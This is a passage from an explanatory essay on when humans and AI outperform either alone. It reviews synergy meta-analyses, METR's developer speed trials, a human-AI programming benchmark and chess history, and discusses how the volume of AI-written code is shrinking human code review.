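| What people received | Estimated synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
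| Feedback | +0.12 |
| The AI's explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| The AI's explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

Explanations without feedback may do harm because people have no way to learn which ones to believe. But the two positive estimates are uncertain enough that the true values could be zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback.

None of this evidence comes from six weeks of cyborg working. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a human then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance, as a centaur would. Their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and more synergy where the human and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

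### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Many of the best-known workplace studies test only augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI did about as well as a two-person team without it. That result is useful to a company deciding how many people to put on a project, but the experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the person still improved on what the AI would have produced without them.

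METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

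Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points on average. The analyst's feeling that her assistant has saved her a week is therefore poor evidence that it has.

The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both margins of error include no change. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty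 without.

A gain in speed can also exaggerate the gain in useful work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that wouldn't have been worth the two days it would otherwise take. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

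### A benchmark that needs both members

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured all three scores on programming problems. The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each solved two problems alone and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant, which ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

| Who worked on the problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|
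| AI alone | 0.67% (3 of 450) |
| Human alone | 18.89% (17 of 90) |
| Pair | 31.11% (28 of 90) |

The pair beat its better member by 12 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had built the problems to produce this kind of result. They kept a problem template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its test versions and no leading model solved more than 10%. They also added tedious work and unfamiliar programming tools so that people would do badly alone. The benchmark therefore shows that there are problems on which a pair outperforms its better member, but not how common they are.

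Fifty-one percent of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed. An AI that almost never solved a problem alone could still suggest the idea that led the pair to a solution, much as the analyst's assistant suggested dividing the market by building age. The AI's score when tested alone would barely reflect that contribution.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem needs both members depends on the model. If a newer model can solve these problems alone, the same experiment could show that the person adds nothing.

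### A stage between human work and AI work

In 2023, some people who study the transition to very powerful AI proposed that each field can pass through three stages. In the first, humans clearly outperform AI, though AI may help a little towards the end. In the second, called the *cyborg period*, humans and AI have comparable power but different strengths, so they do best together. In the third, the human contribution is negligible or harmful, so AI does at least as well alone.

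Fields would reach these stages at different times, and some might skip the middle one or never leave it. Under the proposal, even short cyborg periods could matter a great deal, because people working with AI would have more power than before and would still make the decisions. The order also matters, because people might be better prepared for faster AI research if AI had first improved their ability to coordinate.

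The pair-accuracy formula shows why a middle stage might end. Suppose only the AI improves, while the analyst still catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, as in the first example.

| AI alone | Pair | Share of errors she must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 39% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 81% |
| 97% | 94.9% | Impossible |

A better AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, even though she is no worse at her job. She could stay useful for longer by intervening less often and more accurately. If she rejected only 1% of right answers, she would break even with an AI that is 97% accurate by catching 14% of its errors.

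The stages also depend on how people work. The bird experiment looks like a cyborg period and the hotel experiment like the stage after it, though the AI was equally accurate in both and made mistakes in both. The losses in the meta-analyses show that a pair with different strengths doesn't always outperform its better member, because someone has to know which member to trust on which question.

Different parts of a single field can also be at different stages. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The test covered only two papers, and the graders may have favoured their own approaches. Still, an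 average score for "AI research" would have hidden this difference.

### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example of a field that has gone through all three stages. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Eight years later, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. People could apparently still improve on a computer's play for years after a machine beat the world champion.

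The tournament is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly compared mixed teams with one another. The amateurs may have had better software as well as better judgement about when to rely on it. But the amateurs do resemble the people who gained most in Berger and colleagues' analysis, because chess players get clear feedback from every game.

People now generally put chess in the last stage. It is hard to say when it got there, because a small human contribution takes many games to detect. Chess ratings predict that a player who is D points stronger than an opponent will score on average

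1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If a person adds 20 points to a chess program, the pair should score 52.9% against the same program alone. If 80% of the games are draws, an experimenter would need about 470 games to have a good chance of detecting that. Correspondence chess, in which players may consult programs for days over a move, has an even higher share of draws at the top. A person could be contributing almost nothing there, or something that the results can no longer reveal.

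Chess is also easier for a machine to take over than a market report. The rules don't change, a program can play millions of practice games, and everyone agrees on what winning means. The analyst's client may not know at first whether it wants the most profitable market or the safest one. As long as someone has to find that out by talking to the client, the analyst could remain useful even if the AI's forecasts were all better than hers.

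### How competition can remove the human early

A firm may drop the human while she is still improving accuracy, because the AI works faster alone. Suppose the pair from the first example takes ten minutes over each answer and is right 83.2% of the time, while the AI alone takes one minute and is right 80% of the time. In an hour, the pair produces about 5 right answers and 1 wrong one, while the AI alone produces 48 right and 12 wrong.

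If buyers want all those answers, the firm without the human earns more unless a wrong answer costs it about four times what a right one brings in. This comparison leaves out the analyst's salary, which the firm also saves. The firm may not pay for its errors. If a client enters the wrong market because of a bad forecast, the client bears most of the loss, which may not show up for two years. By then, a more careful competitor may have gone out of business. One reader of *Cyborgism* expected a similar outcome in research.

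*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. Ten months later, the average developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The researchers credit AI with raising output by about 46%, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

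Meanwhile the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People at the company reviewed more code than ever, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. There was more code than the reviewers could read, so this happened without anyone having to decide that human review was useless.

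The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This could mean that human review had added little and the company lost nothing by doing less of it. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had also set out to use AI heavily and paid for it without limits, so other firms may not see the same gains.

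A broader survey of 224 organisations provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor. For accounts they call "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect AI in any of the code, so some of the neglect predates the agents.

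### Measuring when a field has passed the point

An employer can measure what a reviewer adds by saving the AI's answer before she changes it. In the first example, the employer would find 56 repairs and 24 spoiled answers for every 1,000 questions. About 600 answers would usually be enough to show that she was helping. Giving one group of questions to the AI alone and another to the pair would require about 2,300 in each group. The employer would also have to consider how serious each error was, since one repair that stops a client from entering the wrong market could outweigh all 24 spoiled answers.

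This method doesn't work for cyborg working, because by week six there is no separate AI answer to save. Researchers would have to give the same assignments to people alone, to the AI alone and to pairs, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. They should include skilled people who have had months of feedback on their work with the AI, because if only beginners failed to improve on the AI, the reason would more likely be their training than the field. They should also try several ways of dividing the work. A field has probably left the cyborg period when even the best pairs, using the best known methods, no longer outperform the AI alone by enough to matter.

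To find out whether competition removed people too early, someone would also have to track, over the same years, the share of work in which a person can still change the result. If that share fell from 90% to 30% while experiments still showed pairs making fewer serious errors than the AI alone, the field would be losing people who were still useful. A company could test this on its own code by taking the changes that would otherwise skip human review, sending a random tenth of them to a reviewer with enough time to read them, and counting the serious defects in both groups over the following year. It would have to start while it still employed people who could do the reviewing.
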